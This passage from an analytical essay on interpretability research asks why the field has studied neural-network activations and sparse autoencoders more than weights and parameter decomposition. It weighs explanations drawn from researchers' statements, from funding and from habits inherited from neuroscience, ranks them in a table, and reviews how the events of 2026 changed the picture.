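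Parameter decomposition began with far fewer people. Apollo Research, where Sharkey's group developed APD, later decided to focus on testing how AI models behave. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that he agreed with the decision but it left his team "a bit in the lurch". He moved to Goodfire with Braun and Bushnaq. The interviewer pointed out that Goodfire had raised $50 million while Apollo depended on philanthropy, and Sharkey agreed that this could greatly affect how far the work could scale. The move shows that the approach's future could depend on where three people worked, but because the research continued, it is not evidence that a lack of money held the work back.

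### Habits inherited from neuroscience

Sharkey suggests a longer-term cause. He argues that mechanistic interpretability took most of its ideas and methods from neuroscience and related research on neural networks. Looking for the inputs that most activate a neuron, for instance, goes back to experiments on vision by Hubel and Wiesel in 1959. Neuroscientists rarely study the strengths of the connections between neurons, and Sharkey speculates that this is partly because connection strengths are much harder to measure than neural activity.

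Artificial networks don't have this limitation, since researchers can read every weight exactly. If Sharkey is right, interpretability researchers adopted a habit without having the practical problem that caused it. He offers this only as speculation, and his own history of the field suggests that ideas did not pass automatically from neuroscience to interpretability. Neuroscientists may have observed neurons with mixed responses as early as 1998, but interpretability researchers were slow to recognise how serious a problem such neurons were. Olah's group also studied weights in 2020, despite any inherited habit.

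### Attention that outran the results

Another view is that SAEs deserved their early popularity but then received more attention than their results justified. Smith and colleagues suspected this in 2025. Wiblin calls SAEs the field's biggest bet and says they have not lived up to early expectations.

Nanda describes how this could happen. He thinks mechanistic interpretability produces an unusual number of impressive-looking results, and people outside the field hear about the successes without the caveats. He believes that 95% of people who see a research announcement on Twitter never read past the first post. When Anthropic released the version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, few people asked him whether a written instruction could have done the same. (He suspects that it couldn't quite have done.)

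The early enthusiasm was still reasonable. In April 2024, for example, Anthropic tested the most obvious objection to SAEs, which is that a model may not use the features they find. The researchers set features in a small model to zero or doubled them, and compared the effect on the model's loss with that of other changes of the same size. In these preliminary results, changing the features affected the model considerably more than would be expected by chance.

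The number of SAE papers kept rising after the disappointing comparisons of 2025, including those in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. We would expect this if SAEs were getting more attention than their results justified, although some of the later papers study the faults of SAEs. Nanda says he was drawn to the field by the "romantic vision" of understanding an alien mind, but that could just as easily attract people to weights, so it is less helpful in explaining why activations have received more attention.

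### Which explanations have the most support?

The table ranks possible causes of the imbalance by how well the evidence supports them. The order is a judgement, and several of the causes probably reinforced each other.

| Explanation | Type of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding weights requires interpretable activations | Olah's statements about his own research | Parameter decomposition can start with weights |
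| SAEs produced impressive results early | Published dates; statements by Nanda and agarriga | The effect on researchers' choices is inferred |
| A few laboratories and mentors set the direction | Anthropic's estimate of jobs; agarriga's opinion | The estimate covers only one date |
| Weights are too numerous and costly to decompose | Measurements; statements by Sharkey and Goodfire | Many weight-based methods are cheap |
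| Activations are useful for monitoring and steering | Deployed probes; Nanda's statements | The main uses came after the SAE boom |
| Free tools and cheap projects attract beginners | Available tools; Nanda's statement | Simple weight-based projects are also cheap |
| A network has only one set of weights | Inference | Weight-based methods can learn from many inputs |
| The field inherited its habits from neuroscience | Sharkey's speculation | Early researchers did study weights |

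The top two explanations work best together, because Olah's argument explains why researchers started with activations and the quick success of SAEs explains why so many people followed. Interference weights then made it harder to move on from activations to weights.

### Have the events of 2026 changed this?

The argument from size is weaker than it was. Parameter decomposition now works, though imperfectly, on a small language model, and researchers have applied Sparse Weight Decomposition to single matrices in much larger ones. Giving weights a meaning has also become a little easier. Neurons in recent models seem easier to interpret than researchers had thought, and general-purpose AI models can find some structure in weights without special training.

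Researchers can now also go online to browse the subcomponents from Goodfire's decomposition of its four-layer model, with highlights that show where in a text each one matters. But few people have any other reason to study that model, whereas Gemma Scope covers models that many researchers already use.

The practical advantage of activation-based work has grown, however. Probes now monitor public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has used the J-lens in safety tests of its models. Laboratory priorities may also favour activations for some time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that his team has given up its earlier aim of reverse engineering models in favour of problems it can test on today's models. Parameter decomposition does not yet work on large models, so it cannot compete by that standard.
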